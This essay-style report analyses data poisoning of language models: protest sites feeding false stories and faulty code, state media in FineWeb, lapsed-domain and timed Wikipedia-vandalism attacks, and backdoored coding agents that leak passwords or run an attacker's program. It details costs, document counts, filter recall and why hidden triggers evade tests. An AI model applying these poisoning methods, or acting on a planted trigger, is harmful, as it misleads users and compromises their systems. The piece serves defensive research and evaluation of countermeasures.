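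Messing, a co-author of the paper, has since repeated part of the work on newer models, giving them half of a phrase from state media and checking whether they supplied the other half. They did so considerably more often than models from 2023 and 2024. Newer models may just be better at memorising everything, so this doesn't establish that propaganda influences them more, but it suggests that developers haven't filtered the material out.

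Protesters can't easily match the scale and coordination of state media. Li and colleagues counted 8.26 million pages from Russian state outlets and 2.35 million from Chinese ones in the English part of FineWeb, a public dataset, alone. Zhang and colleagues searched two of FineWeb's crawls and found a single page of protest material. The state media pages accumulated over twelve years, and many push the same message because a government coordinates them. Members of r/poisonAI agree on a story now and then, but most of their inventions appear only once.

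State media have the most room to influence models in languages with little other text. They supply 17.8 per cent of the Uyghur pages in the multilingual version of FineWeb and 7.8 per cent of the Belarusian ones, compared with about 0.2 per cent of the Chinese ones. An organised group writing in a small language would therefore need far fewer pages to make up a noticeable share than the protesters who write in English, one of the hardest languages to influence.

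Honest publishers have also changed the mix of crawled pages by withdrawing theirs. The share of English state-media pages that came from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp rise after 2024 mainly to independent broadcasters that had begun to refuse crawlers. State media made up only 0.19 per cent of all English pages in 2025.

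### No known case of a protest changing a frontier model

None of these cases shows a protest changing a frontier model's parameters, and the journalists and researchers who have followed the campaigns describe no other case that does. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely we would be to hear about a success.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a protest has already altered a frontier model. If an alteration would have had an 80 per cent chance of becoming public by now, hearing nothing should lower that estimate to about 2 per cent. If the chance of it becoming public was only 10 per cent, the estimate should fall only to about 9 per cent.

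Independent testers score new models and would see a large drop, so the absence of reported damage counts somewhat against the campaigners' most ambitious hope, severe general degradation. It is little evidence about narrower effects, such as a backdoor or a single false belief, which testers could more easily miss.

Developers could tell us more, since they hold the training corpora. Tilde, a Latvian language-technology company, reports in *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) that before training it removed the Pravda network's websites, along with other sites that the European Union had sanctioned or that appeared on lists of disinformation sources. Tilde believed it was the first developer to do this. But because it removed the pages, we can't learn from its account whether they would have done any harm.

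Large developers publish system cards, which report on the testing of new models, and some also publish accounts of incidents. A card that doesn't mention poisoning would be hard to interpret, because the developer may have looked and found nothing, or may not have looked. A developer that found a successful attack might keep quiet to avoid encouraging others, or because it hadn't finished repairing the damage. Campaigners can't treat a lack of reports as evidence of a cover-up, because a company with nothing to report would also publish none.

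Outsiders could test the effect of the false stories without waiting for the companies. They could take a model whose training data runs well into 2026, turn off search and ask how JD Vance died, then ask the same question about a politician r/poisonAI has not targeted.

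## What the protests show about training on web data

The defences that AI companies use against protesters' pages also have to stop people who publish poison without telling anyone.

### A protest and a quiet attacker

Poison Fountain's makers want models to write worse code for everyone. A covert attacker might want one company's coding agent to leak passwords, and would prefer that nobody else noticed. These aims largely determine how much poisoned material each needs. Making even 1 per cent of the code in a large corpus faulty would take about ten million files. The attacker's backdoor might take a few hundred documents, or thousands if the planted behaviour is complicated.

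A quiet attacker can also choose an easy target, such as a language with little text online, an obscure subject or a public dataset that many developers reuse. Poison Fountain's volunteers have less choice of target, because they serve the same kind of material to whichever AI crawlers visit and hope that a frontier developer keeps some of it.

A quiet attacker also benefits from being able to wait. Developers still train on web pages that Common Crawl saved before 2023, so a page that enters the archive today could reach new models for years. Protesters' pages last just as long, but a campaign needs visible results to keep its volunteers, and Poison Fountain already depends heavily on one developer.

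A lone attacker working in secret has to get the poison right without help, and may learn whether it worked only when a model comes out many months later. Even for Hu and colleagues, one of two ways of writing the poison almost never worked. The secret attacker is probably a greater risk to a frontier model than the protesters are, but mainly because the protesters' task is so much harder.

Protesters also help developers by announcing what they do. Of the 465 Reddit threads about anti-AI tools that Zhang and colleagues read, 108 were release announcements. A developer who reads such a thread can block the sites it names, download samples and train a classifier to recognise similar text. Recognising the style of one known source should be easier than finding the errors in each document.

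Zhang and colleagues' search of Reddit illustrates how much easier it is to find posts about something with a distinctive name. They scanned the posts they had collected for known tools and actions, then checked a random sample of the posts the scan had not flagged. They estimate that the scan caught virtually every post about image-altering tools and crawler traps, which have distinctive names, but only 9 per cent of posts about opting out of training, which often name no tool. A developer searching a corpus for unnamed poison has a similar problem.

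### Lapsed domains and timed edits

Until 2023, most research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the training data, and studied the effects. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) identified two ways an outsider could get poison into a dataset.

The first attack affected image datasets such as LAION-400M, which contain captions and web addresses but not the pictures, so each user has to download the pictures from the web. Some of the websites no longer exist, and anyone can buy a lapsed domain name and put different pictures at the old addresses. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures.

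They bought a few such domains for each of ten datasets, served no pictures and counted the visitors. In six months, they recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They then replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it to match pictures with text. The attack made the model misidentify a chosen picture 60 per cent of the time, although the poison was 0.00025 per cent of the dataset.

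They also looked for signs that someone had already done this. In an older dataset of 3.3 million pictures, one domain had changed hands and now served different pictures, but its new owner was only showing advertisements. A check of several thousand domains in LAION-400M found nothing malicious. This is some evidence that quiet attacks using this method were rare at the time.

The second weakness was in Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but AI developers train on periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia, and a snapshot keeps any vandalism present when an article is copied. Carlini and colleagues found that the copying followed a predictable schedule. From records of past edits, they estimated that a vandal who timed edits to that schedule could have put false text into the snapshot's copies of 6.5 per cent of English articles. They made no edits themselves, and they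 expected bans and limits on editing to keep a real attacker well below that figure.

Dataset makers have partly fixed the first problem. After the researchers contacted them, the makers of six of the ten datasets published a hash for each picture, which is a short code calculated from the file. If the file changes, it no longer matches its hash, and a downloader can reject it. But three datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

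Checking hashes also discards a lot of data, because pictures on the web change for ordinary reasons, such as when a site resizes them. The older dataset, from 2018, had 3.3 million pictures. Of these, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million exactly matched the originals. A developer who enforced the check would lose about three-fifths of the pictures still online, nearly all of them presumably harmless.

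Carlini and colleagues suggested that Wikipedia copy articles in random order, or hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. They estimated that a one-day delay would let editors catch 90 per cent of vandalism, compared with 50 per cent for five minutes. Wikimedia (2026), which runs Wikipedia, has since introduced a new export system and cut its snapshots from two a month to one. This gives vandals fewer chances, but staff described the new files only as more stable and didn't mention poisoning, so it's unclear whether the timing is now harder to predict.

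Neither repair would do much about poison on a protester's own website. A page poisoned from the start will match its hash, and it has no volunteer editors to correct it.

### One archive, many models

Developers of open models depend heavily on a single source, Common Crawl. Graf and colleagues report that it supplies 97 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3 and all of those in DCLM and FineWeb, two other widely used public datasets. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), the archive holds more than 300 billion pages, none from behind a login. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-3 among the models trained on filtered Common Crawl text.

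We know less about the training data of current frontier models. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) says that most developers use a web crawl that at least partly overlaps with Common Crawl. But *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) notes that the largest companies keep secret where their data comes from, for commercial reasons.

A page that an attacker gets into Common Crawl can reach many developers at once, though it still has to pass their filters. Developers' reliance on one public archive also helps defenders, because anyone can search it. Zhang and colleagues could therefore count the protest pages in Common Crawl, and the Atlantic Council's researchers could measure the Pravda network's presence there. Outsiders cannot search an AI company's private crawl.

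Graf and colleagues warn that smaller languages are more vulnerable to poisoning because they have less genuine text to outweigh the poison. Developers of multilingual models also tend to rely more on Wikipedia. Carlini and colleagues judged that 22 of the 35 other-language editions they studied were easier to poison than the English one. A well-timed vandal could have got false text into 8.2 per cent of articles in the median edition and 25.3 per cent in the most vulnerable one. These figures predate the changes to the snapshots.

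Graf and colleagues also think that developers who publicly document their data may be easier targets, because attackers can read which sources and filters they use. This is plausible, but they note that researchers don't yet know how much this information would help attackers. However, Zhang and colleagues could find a page from a crawler trap in FineWeb only because that corpus is public.

### Why a good filter can miss a few documents

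Developers choose most of their filters by whether the remaining text makes a better model on average. If 250 documents in a corpus of 15 billion were poisoned, or one in 60 million, removing them would not measurably change the text's average quality or the model's test scores, so the usual process would give developers no reason to choose a filter that catches them. Reflection AI chose its filtering rules after scoring thousands of sample pages. A random sample of 10,000 documents from the hypothetical corpus would have about a one in 6,000 chance of containing any poisoned ones.

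Poisoned documents can also be well written. The more effective kind of poison in Hu and colleagues' work was ordinary prose, which they say leaves little for a filter to recognise. They conclude that filters would need "near-perfect recall", meaning that they would have to catch nearly every poisoned document.

We can work out what that means for a simple backdoor. If a crawler collects *N* poisoned documents and a filter has recall *R*, the number that get through is

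*N* × (1 − *R*).

In the gibberish experiment, 100 poisoned documents were too few to work at any model size. To let fewer than 100 through, a filter must catch more than 90 per cent of 1,000 poisoned documents, 99 per cent of 10,000, or 99.9 per cent of 100,000. If a more harmful behaviour takes 10,000 documents to plant, catching just over 90 per cent of 100,000 would be enough. A developer worried about general degradation can use a much weaker filter, because catching half the poison roughly halves the damage.

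Current filters vary widely in how much poison they catch. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for image-caption datasets that caught an average of 98.4 per cent of the poison across 19 test collections, and at least 90 per cent in each. Three older filters averaged between 7.4 and 46.9 per cent. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports much worse results for text, using standard tools for spotting unusual text on a mix of 100 poisoned examples and 5,040 clean ones. Most of the tools' settings found none of the poison, and the best missed more than half, even though poison made up about 2 per cent of the data.

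High recall also means losing clean data. TraceGuard removed 5.4 per cent of it, which may seem acceptable to developers who already discard most of the web text they collect. If a filter for text did equally well on the 15 billion documents above, it would flag about 246 of the 250 poisoned ones along with 810 million clean ones. The developer could delete them all, but couldn't tell from the flagged documents whether anyone had attacked.

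### Do defenders have the advantage?

When Anthropic published the 250-document result, it argued that poisoning is "somewhat defense-favored" because an attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first, and the developer can then inspect the data and the trained model and adapt. In ordinary hacking, the order is often reversed, since a company releases its software and attackers can then study it. Anthropic concluded that publicity about poisoning would help defenders more than attackers.

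The argument works well for protests. Poison Fountain launched about three months after the result came out, and its makers cite published poisoning research. The publicity may well have encouraged the campaign, but this is the kind of campaign that developers can most easily study.

A hidden trigger takes away much of the defender's advantage. Hu and colleagues say that ordinary tests give "no hint" of the backdoors in their agents. Testing every possible trigger is impractical. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ three-token sequences, and testing a million of them every second would take about 32 years.

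Searching the data is more promising if the trigger is an odd string, because a developer can look for strings that appear in a few hundred documents and almost nowhere else. But many product codes and usernames in a large corpus also fit this description. Hu and colleagues' more effective trigger was ordinary text that could naturally appear in a user's request, so this search would probably not have found it.

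Attackers can also sometimes wait until defenders have acted. Carlini and colleagues bought lapsed domains and could have changed the pictures there after the dataset's makers had checked them. The command that Hu and colleagues planted ran a program from the attacker's server, so the attacker could rewrite the program after the model's release.

A developer who knows about an attack may still be unable to remove the poison. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) tested several ways of cleaning poisoned data, including some for a defender who knew exactly how the attack worked and what it targeted, and concluded that poison can survive data cleaning.

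Anthropic also argues that attackers find it hard to get particular pages into a corpus. Carlini and colleagues had shown that this cost $60 for some image datasets in 2023. It is probably harder for text from the open web, where Graf and colleagues estimate that each page an attacker tries has a 0.13 per cent chance of being included. That rate would not stop a determined attacker with automated tools, though it would stop a lazy one.

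Defenders have one lasting advantage because the evidence stays in the corpus. If someone discovers a trigger, the developer can search its stored data for every document containing that trigger, see where those documents came from, and remove everything from those sources before training the next model. The attacker can't alter the stored copies.

### Proposed defences and their costs

A developer can trace poison this way only if it has recorded where each document came from, when a crawler saved it and how software changed it afterwards. Keeping these records costs little compared with training a frontier model, but using them to filter data is harder. Hu and colleagues suggest preferring trusted sources and giving anonymous web text less weight, but much anonymous text is useful, and developers working in smaller languages can least do without it. Carlini and colleagues think any judgement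 about which websites to trust would be "ad-hoc at best". A trusted address can also change owners, as the lapsed domains did, so a record needs the date as well as the address.

Graf and colleagues propose treating comments separately from the rest of a page, either by deleting them before filtering or by filtering them more strictly. This would address the weakness they found, that a short comment barely changes the filter's score for the whole page. But on some pages the comments are the most useful part. A programming question may be worthless without the replies, and a text-extraction program would have to distinguish useful discussion from spam on millions of differently designed sites.

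Website owners could help reduce poisoning through comments by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post or using moderation tools that spot repetitive comments. WordPress, a program for running websites, accounts for 85.2 per cent of the pages with comments in Graf and colleagues' sample, so better default settings in WordPress could protect much of the web. Some honest readers would stop commenting if they had to register. None of these measures would affect protesters who publish on their own sites.

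Another suggestion is to compare copies of the same page from different crawls and treat pages with new comments as riskier. Developers would have to keep and match several copies of billions of pages. They would also get many false alarms, because active discussions gain legitimate comments every day. The check can't help with new websites, which have no earlier copy. A developer could wait to use a page until it has been online for several months, but the model would then know less about recent events.

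Carlini and colleagues also mention trusting a picture's caption only if the two appear together on many websites. A similar rule for text would remove most of r/poisonAI's one-off inventions. It would also remove facts reported by only one local newspaper or specialist, and an attacker could get around it by controlling enough sites.

Since developers can't guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check what an agent does. Even if a trigger is well hidden, the agent still has to run a harmful command, and other software can inspect the command first. Developers can run agents in isolated environments, give them only the access a task requires and ask a person to approve risky steps. These precautions also protect against ordinary mistakes and malicious instructions in web pages the agent reads.

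The main drawback is that asking permission for every command slows an agent down, and a user who has approved 50 harmless commands may not read the 51st. Checks on actions also do little to stop false statements. A chatbot that recommends a mediocre brand of hiking boots hasn't run any command, so the software has nothing to block.
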